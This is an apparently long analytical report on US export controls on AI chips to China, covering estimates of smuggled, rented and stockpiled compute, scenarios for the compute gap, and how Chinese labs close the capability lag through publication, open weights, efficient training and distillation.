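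Open countries also had nuclear accidents and concealed some of them, but they seem to have corrected themselves faster. After Three Mile Island, a presidential commission published an account of the Davis-Besse warning within seven months, and American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to pass such reports between plants. The operators at Chernobyl still didn't know the real causes of the Leningrad accident more than ten years after it happened. This comparison rests on a handful of accidents, though, and leaves out the near misses that closed and open countries handled well.

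### Sharing safety knowledge with a rival

Governments have sometimes helped an enemy make its nuclear weapons safer. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without the right code. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to have such locks too, because a Soviet officer who fired a missile without orders could start a war that neither government wanted. They described the idea in public and to Soviet contacts.

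In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares that decision with later American choices about China, Pakistan and Russia. Washington declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s or with Pakistan after 2001, although it helped Pakistan with other kinds of nuclear security. It cooperated much more closely with Russia after the Cold War. Ding argues that the difference depends partly on the technology. A government can share a simple idea in a speech, but a complicated safety system also involves tacit knowledge, so engineers from both countries have to work together. They can do that only if earlier scientific contact has built some trust, as it had between American and Russian weapons laboratories. Cutting scientific ties may therefore remove the means of sharing safety technology later.

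Critics of sharing safety technology argue that it can make a rival more dangerous. A government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons among more units or keep them ready to fire. Engineers who explain how to build locks into warheads may also reveal something about warhead design. Helping a country that built its bomb in defiance of other states could also look like a reward. Supporters reply that the rival will have the weapons anyway and that a stolen or accidentally fired one threatens everybody.

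The reply works well for the Soviet case, where American officials could explain the principle of a coded lock without handing over a design. It is weaker for complex systems, which require closer cooperation and so reveal more about each side's weapons. Recipients can also distrust the help. Pakistani officials worried that American locks might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons.

Civilian reactors raise fewer of these problems, and after Chernobyl the companies that ran them began sharing what they knew directly instead of relying on governments to do it. In May 1989 operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members report failures to one another and send teams of experienced staff to inspect one another's plants. India and Pakistan, which have fought several wars, both have operators that belong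 to WANO.

WANO keeps its inspection reports confidential, on the theory that managers will admit more to colleagues than to journalists or regulators. Under a similar arrangement, the staff at Kursk and Chernobyl, who most needed to know about the 1975 Leningrad accident, could have learned of it without the public being told. But confidentiality also removes outside pressure to act on what the inspectors find. TEPCO was a WANO member when the tsunami struck Fukushima in 2011, and the other members had not made it build a higher seawall.

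## How much computing power do export controls keep from Chinese AI developers?

Nobody counted the computers that CoCom kept out of the Soviet Union. The effect of American controls on AI chips is easier to measure, because a handful of companies design nearly all of these chips and most publish sales figures. Analysts can therefore estimate how much compute Chinese developers have and where they got it, although smugglers don't report their sales.

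The usual unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, released in 2022. A chip that does half as many calculations per second counts as half an H100. The unit leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal when a finished model answers users.

### The rules since October 2022

On October 7, 2022, BIS began requiring a license to export to China any chip with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. The rule stopped sales of the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China.

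Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did roughly as much arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but had slower links that kept them under the second threshold. Chinese customers bought about 240,000 of them in a year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 count by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security stopped these sales a year after the first rule. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test of link speed with one of processing power per unit of chip area. The license requirement for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad dates from November 17, 2023.

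Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of its best chip of the time, the H200, but unusually fast memory. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better than the H100 at running trained models. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a license for the H20, which stopped sales, and in July it relented. China then restricted imports of the chip.

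The US government has also reversed larger policies. In its last days the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and controlled the weights of some closed models. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its conditions cap shipments of each product to China at half of what American customers receive, and require the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who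 might use the chips remotely.

The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and mainly restricts remote access. Until then, Chinese companies could legally rent thousands of H100s in Malaysia, although they could not buy them. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a combined processing score of 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, far below the tens of thousands used in a frontier training run. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such customers. Operators who already had Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license.

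The same rule requires licenses for AI chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the user is an American company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department saw a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers there would send the chips on to other countries. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, and formally repeals most of the 2025 framework, including the control on model weights.

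### Smuggling

Smugglers usually set up or use a company outside China that has no obvious need for thousands of chips. They order servers in its name and ship them to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so dealers there can advertise.

The most careful public estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts the computing power smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. *Diversion and resale* combines two estimates. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported missing or diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts this figure for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then scales it up on the assumption that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the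 number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sold, which gives about 700,000. The average of the simulated results is 660,000, above the midpoint of the two estimates, because both distributions have a long tail of very large values.

The two methods agree fairly well, but neither is very reliable. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the reported diversions, so a single new indictment can shift the result. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The guess about detection rates affects the result even more, and Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

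SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, gives a larger figure. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, not counting the versions Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. The figure comes from a commercial model that tracks AI chips from the factory to their destination and looks for chips that never turn up in a known data center. Outsiders can't check most of the model's inputs.

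The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can power depends on how much each one draws. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* puts the number at up to 1.5 million, which works out to one kilowatt per chip. But a complete server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would power nearly 1.2 million H100s. The newer B200 draws more power but does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic, so the same electricity would support about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Counting the power used for cooling would lower the last two estimates. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of all Chinese data centers at over 24 gigawatts, including those that run ordinary websites and business software.

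Public trade statistics offer a partial check. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that goes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal, but the machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, about the price of an AI server. The paper estimates this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of it could be licensed H200s, though probably no more than about $2 billion at those prices.

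At the price in the Supermicro case, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 for the preceding years gives roughly 1.3 million, which is within the range that 1.5 gigawatts implies. SemiAnalysis counts almost a year more of smuggling than Epoch AI, so the two may disagree less than their headline numbers suggest.

Smuggled chips also cost Chinese developers more and come without Nvidia's help when something breaks. Epoch AI reports that they can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, much like the premium that Soviet buyers paid for Western technology.

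### Data centers abroad and the Megaspeed case

Renting chips abroad may give Chinese developers more compute than smuggling does. ChinaTalk's median estimate for rented compute is about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk listed known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle built for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then assumed a plausible size for each and added an allowance for unreported projects. It calls this the most uncertain part of its count, and none of the big American cloud companies would say how much of their compute goes to Chinese customers. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 BIS was also trying to map the rentals, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

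The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a company registered in Singapore. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes how the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025 and leased them from Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. The rules generally allowed this as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. But Megaspeed's independence was doubtful. Alibaba reportedly lent it money against its Malaysian business, and *New York Times* reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

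American officials also suspect that Megaspeed sent some chips into China. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at Washington's request, it found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia said it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later checked more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

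The case shows how slowly enforcement can work. *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group's December 2026 study of American technology controls, summarizes press reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. According to those reports, the department also delayed for months before adding Megaspeed to the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license for American goods. It added Megaspeed on November 23, 2026. Two weeks earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to Tang (2026), *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*. Nvidia has since reinstated him.

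Patel and colleagues argue that the United States should let Chinese developers rent chips abroad, because American companies earn the money, American officials can monitor the renters, and Washington can cut them off almost at once. These are real advantages over smuggled chips, which Washington can neither see nor switch off. But a developer that is cut off keeps the models it has already trained. Until November 2026, nobody in Washington had a full list of the renters, so officials could do little of this monitoring.

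The November rule seems to have had an immediate effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told the companies that build its AI servers to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Data center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans for such projects. They see one remaining gap, because Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would regulate remote use directly.

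### Stockpiles and foreign foundries

Export controls apply to future sales, so Chinese companies keep the chips they bought before a rule took effect. ChinaTalk estimates that the A100s, A800s, H800s, H20s and AMD chips they bought legally add up to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. The 1.5 million H20s make up nearly half of that. Most buyers knew that tighter rules were likely, so they had reason to stock up. A stockpile becomes less useful as newer chips come out, but a country can rely on it during the years it takes to find other suppliers.

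The largest single leak in the export controls may have been at a foundry. The controls bar the Chinese company Huawei from having the Ascend AI chips it designs made at TSMC in Taiwan, but SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. Huawei's 910B uses one die and its 910C uses two. Based on ChinaTalk's performance figures, 2.9 million dies would provide about a million H100-equivalents in either product, if none were lost in assembly.

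That is more than all the Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count, which total about 700,000 H100-equivalents and are listed as Chinese production. SMIC, the main Chinese foundry, made some of these chips, but SemiAnalysis thinks Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the Taiwanese dies. Much of China's apparent success in replacing foreign chips therefore came from a foreign factory. Since early 2025, foundries have had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and the November 2026 rule allows fewer kinds of evidence to rebut that presumption.

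### How much is left

ChinaTalk's count looks like this at about the start of 2026:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
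| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

A colleague of the author's separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates could still be off by a lot. The total is about a seventh of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Smuggled and rented chips make up about half of the Chinese total, which matches Grunewald's estimate for late 2026.

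The total has grown quickly since. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article about a study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, China had access to 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027. IFP expected rented compute to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million over the same period. IFP made that forecast before the November rule, which is meant to stop this growth.

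These numbers don't measure how much compute the controls keep out, because that depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in an open market. Orders for Nvidia's H200 give some indication. IFP (2026) cites reports that Chinese buyers had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January 2026, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so these orders equaled about 70 percent of all the compute China then had. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 have arrived.

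Companies often order more than they need when they expect shortages, so 2 million probably overstates real demand. But even the 700,000 in stock would have raised China's total by a quarter. So few arrived partly because of Beijing's own policy, in addition to the American rules. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to forgo American chips so that Chinese companies will rely on domestic ones. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the loss is due to this policy.

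### Two scenarios for 2030

Rhodium Group defines the compute gap as the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including compute they rent. It estimates how the gap would change under two American policies.

If Washington strictly enforced the controls by shutting down smuggling and remote access and withdrawing the H200 licenses, the 2027 gap in computing power would double from 6 times to 12 times. After that, the gap would depend mostly on how fast Chinese factories can increase their output. By 2030 it would be 17 times if output grows slowly and 5 times if it grows quickly.

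Under the looser policy, the US would still block ways around its export controls but would let Chinese developers rent compute from the big American cloud companies. The gap would peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall by 2030 to 5 times if Chinese chip output is weak or 3 times if it is strong.

Strict enforcement widens the 2030 gap from 5 times to 17 if Chinese factories fail, but only from 3 times to 5 if they succeed. This comparison assumes that American policy doesn't affect Chinese chip output. Critics such as Huang argue that tighter controls would push China to make more of its own chips. If they are right, strict enforcement would lead to strong output and loose enforcement to weak output, and the 2030 gap would be 5 times either way. Strict enforcement would then give a larger lead only in the years before 2030. Anthropic and others who favor strict controls think those years matter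 most, because AI may soon be able to do much of the work of building its successors. Rhodium Group's best guess is an outcome between the two scenarios.

### From a ratio to months

A ratio of 12 to 1 sounds overwhelming, but American compute has been growing so fast that the United States itself had a twelfth of its current compute not long ago. If its compute grows by a factor g each year, China's total today equals the American total of t years ago when gᵗ equals the ratio. Solving for t and converting to months gives:

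months behind in compute = 12 × ln(ratio) / ln(g)

Take g = 4, a round number chosen for illustration. A ratio of 4 is then exactly 12 months. A ratio of 7 is 12 × 1.95 / 1.39, or about 17 months, and a ratio of 12 is about 21 and a half. Rhodium Group's scenarios become:

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese output | 2030, strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, 21.5 months | 17 times, 24.5 months | 5 times, 14 months |
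| Looser policy | 7 times, 17 months | 5 times, 14 months | 3 times, 9.5 months |

At this growth rate, doubling the gap always adds six months, whether it goes from 2x to 4x or from 6x to 12x, so the benefit of strict enforcement in 2027 can usefully be measured in months. How much six months matters depends on how a government plans to use the time.

The delay in months depends heavily on the growth rate g, because a given ratio amounts to a longer delay when compute grows more slowly. If American compute only doubled each year, a ratio of 7 would mean a delay of 34 months and a ratio of 12 would mean 43. Growth will probably slow at some point because of the cost of chips and electricity, so the 2030 columns likely understate the delay.

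### Why a national total is not one training run

A developer can't train a model on all the chips in a country, because they belong to dozens of companies and many are used to answer users' questions. The chips in a single training run also have to exchange data constantly, so they usually sit in one data center or a few closely linked ones. Smuggled chips often arrive in batches of a few hundred, and Nvidia and Huawei chips are hard to combine because they need different software.

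The largest sites are therefore a better guide to training than the national total. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centers. It estimates that the campus has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, and will remain far behind until at least 2028. That is a gap of about 14 times, more than twice Rhodium Group's national figure of 6.

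Serving users widens the gap further. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 60 units of compute and uses 20 to serve users, while China has 10 and uses 7. That leaves 40 units for research in the United States and 3 in China, so a sixfold gap in total compute becomes a roughly 13-fold gap in research compute. This may help explain why IFP estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China.

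Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because the clusters in Southeast Asia are large and use the newest chips. The delay in sending data to and from China seems unlikely to prevent Chinese developers from using them for big training runs, since the heavy traffic stays inside the data center and engineers can start and monitor a run from another continent. ChinaTalk doubts that the delay allows such runs, but Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

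A country with less compute can still train large models by concentrating it. The 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate are about as much as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. If one Chinese company controlled them all, it could train models as large as xAI's. A follower can also skip many of the leader's failed experiments. With g = 4, IFP's ratio of 16 would put Chinese developers two years behind in training compute, yet IFP finds that their best models trail American ones by only about six and a half months.

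## How do AI capabilities reach a country that lacks the best chips?

Chinese models trail American ones by far less time than one would expect from the gap in training compute. Part of this discrepancy may come from how people measure the lag. The rest comes from ways to gain capabilities without the best chips, mainly published research, open-weight models, distillation and training methods that use less compute.

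### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from dozens of benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. American companies have made every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

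The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office that tests AI models, borrows a method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as questions, then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, assuming that:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, we would expect GPT-5.5 to succeed about 93 percent of the time.

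Other indexes give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives a figure half that size. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed," according to Business Today (2026).

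| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Business Today | Stanford AI Index, March 2026 | 2.7 percent |
| The Next Web | Bloomberg Intelligence, July 2026 | 6 percent |
| China Daily | Top Chinese and American models, October 2026 | About 3 percent |

Percentage gaps between models are hard to interpret because they depend on the test and on where its scale starts. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics contest where GPT-5.5 scored 100, the maximum, so the contest could not show a larger lead. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found gaps from 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the metric.

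A small percentage gap in scores can represent a lag of several months. In early 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, which was only about 5 percent of the leader's score.

Companies also choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched two-month-old American models, while CAISI found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). But when British and American government testers asked models to write software exploits, the strongest American models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary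 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

SPAR Research found that developers' own scores are about 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, and that this difference does not vary significantly between American and Chinese companies. Comparing a Chinese company's own scores with independent scores for American models will therefore make the gap between the two countries look too small. CAISI is part of the US government, which has a stake in the comparison, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

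The lag also varies by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model, released in June, about six months behind the American frontier overall but only four months behind in cybersecurity.

All these figures compare models that companies have released. If American labs wait four months before releasing a finished model and Chinese labs wait one, the lag between finished models is three months longer than the lag between released ones. Outsiders rarely know how long each lab waits. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, as saying that the gap "may in fact be widening," and adds that American companies largely keep their strongest models private. OpenAI and Anthropic were already building the next competitors to Kimi K3 when it came out, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Released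 models show what most users can get, but finished models are the better comparison for judging who will reach a new capability first.

### Papers and code

American export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public, such as papers and code. Papers spread ideas well, and sometimes a product announcement is enough to spread them. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but did not explain its training in detail. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, along with a paper describing how it was trained. DeepSeek gave the model problems with checkable answers and reinforced whatever reasoning led to correct ones.

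Chinese labs also publish a lot of their work. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to a House committee in April 2026, said that American researchers recognize genuine innovations in these papers. Because the labs publish, a method that works at one Chinese company soon spreads to the others. Soviet institutes, by contrast, often could not learn what neighboring institutes were doing.

Papers can't replace experience or chips, since a reader still needs compute to test whether an idea works at a larger scale. Alibaba's Lin, quoted by eWeek, said that meeting daily demand took up the vast majority of its compute, while OpenAI and others were putting massive resources into next-generation research.

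### Open-weight models

A developer can download and use an open-weight model without having the chips needed to train it. Chinese developers studied and adapted Meta's Llama models when those were among the best available. By mid-2026 they had less to gain from downloading American models, because the strongest open-weight models were Chinese.

A downloaded model has only the capabilities it had at release, and running it takes chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each would fill the memory of 35 H100s, and answering questions takes additional memory. Many countries and universities could therefore download K3 but not serve it to many people.

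American export controls don't stop these downloads, and no licensing rule can recall files that people have already copied.

American companies now benefit from Chinese openness as well. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, reports that most Chinese labs publish their code and weights and charge far less than foreign competitors. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Luong describes a loop in which wide use helps the labs improve their models, which attracts more users.

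In a report of November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees called American use of Chinese models a security risk. Their examples, according to The Record (November 2026), were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs wanted to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. Such a ban could protect the United States from hidden flaws or dependence on a rival, but it would be a self-imposed isolation in which American companies lose cheap tools that work well.

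### Cheaper training

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that got more out of limited chips. Its technical report on V3, a model from December 2024, describes a training run on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia designed for China with slower links between chips. The run took 2.79 million chip-hours, or about 57 days.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each word or word fragment, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves time and memory, and compressed the record a model keeps of earlier text. Its engineers also set aside part of each chip to manage communication with other chips, which partly made up for the H800's slow links.

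DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. It said that this left out earlier research and experiments, but some commentators still compared the figure with American labs' entire budgets. If the final run took the same share of research compute as such runs did at Z.ai and MiniMax in 2024, the total research compute for V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $45 million. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute that year, though it was working on much more than one model.

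Later Chinese models have also been cheap to run, but not dramatically cheaper than the closest American ones. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on seven benchmarks. The Chinese model cost less on five, and across all seven it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. Kimi K3 cost $0.95 per task in one comparison, against $1.06 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Prices also reflect profit margins, so they are only a rough guide to how much compute a model uses.

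Export controls affect the development of better methods only indirectly. They leave developers with fewer chips for experiments, but they also give them a strong reason to look for such methods. Developers clearly devised the workaround for slow links between chips in response to the controls, while mixture of experts and low-precision arithmetic would save money in any country.

Efficiency gains also help the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance as the cost falls. The performance effect lets developers who already had enough compute reach a higher level. A follower therefore reaches the leader's earlier level while the leader, with more chips, moves on to a new one.

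Their argument helps explain why the Chinese lag is shorter than the two years that a 16-fold gap in training compute alone implies. That estimate assumed that American training compute grows fourfold a year (g = 4) and ignored better methods. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor a each year, and both countries use them, a country with R times less compute is behind by:

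months behind = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g × a)

By a typical estimate, language models become three times as efficient each year. With g = 4 and R = 16, this gain shortens the lag from 24 months to about 13, which accounts for more than half of the difference between 24 months and the 6.5 months that IFP measured.

The formula assumes that the follower learns of new methods immediately. If American labs kept new methods secret for six months, the lag would rise to about 16 months. Better methods therefore shorten the lag but do not eliminate it, and secrecy at American companies adds to the effect of chip controls.

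Pilz, Heim and Brown also argue that if extra compute yields diminishing returns, the leader gains little from its additional chips and followers catch up in practice. This has already happened on high school mathematics contests, where nearly every leading model gets almost full marks, but not on difficult software and cybersecurity tasks.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives the developer indirect access to compute that the stronger model's owner has already paid for. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), gives an example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they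 used to train a Qwen model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is appealing because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can use it many times.

American companies accuse Chinese labs of secretly distilling their models on a large scale. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had disguised their location to get around its restrictions, according to Fox News. Anthropic alleged that Chinese labs had used 24,000 fake accounts. In September, Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). OpenAI said users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The same month, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are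 tightening the gap with the US*).

DeepSeek denied part of the charge in 2025, during peer review of its R1 paper for *Nature*. It said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model probably contained AI-written text. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see the accusations as an extension of an older American story about Chinese theft, and expect them to lead to controls on models and algorithms.

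Distillation is generally legal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. Export controls on chips don't cover it. The companies defend against it by closing accounts, detecting suspicious patterns of questions and hiding their models' full reasoning.

The two sides disagree about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan also thinks it can improve models only to a limited extent. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said distillation could not explain Kimi K3's performance, even though OpenAI has an interest in blaming it.

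A rough calculation supports the view that distillation can supplement a developer's own training but can't replace it. If each of the 23 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (pieces of words), they would total 46 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 300 times as many. But 46 billion tokens would be a very large amount for the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write code and use tools.

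A student model learns mainly what its developer thinks to ask about, and only what the teacher model will answer. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at writing exploits than on general benchmarks. This would make sense if American models refuse many requests for exploits, although a shortage of compute for training on long tasks could have the same effect. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs, which is the position Soviet engineers were in when they copied IBM.

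### A wider gap in 2027?

CNBC reported on November 29, 2026, that tighter chip access and limits on distillation could widen the performance gap through 2027 (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which would be longer than the average since 2023 but well within the range Chinese developers have already recovered from.

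The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. The new rule on remote access could push the release into early 2027 or later. Moonshot, which rents its training compute abroad, expects to take a year or more between major models, up from six months, if it loses that access completely. It has reportedly started to distill Google and Meta models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have become harder to copy.

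A lab that releases models less often has a larger average lag, even if each model is just as close to the frontier at release. Suppose each new model is six months behind when it comes out, and the lab falls another month behind every month until the next one. Its average lag is nine months if it releases a model every six months and twelve if it releases one a year. China's overall lag would grow less, because other Chinese labs release models in between.

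These reports rely on anonymous sources, who may have an incentive to blame Washington for delays that had other causes. They also cover only the first weeks of the November rule. But they are the best evidence so far that distillation matters, since we would not expect safeguards against it to slow labs that hardly used it.

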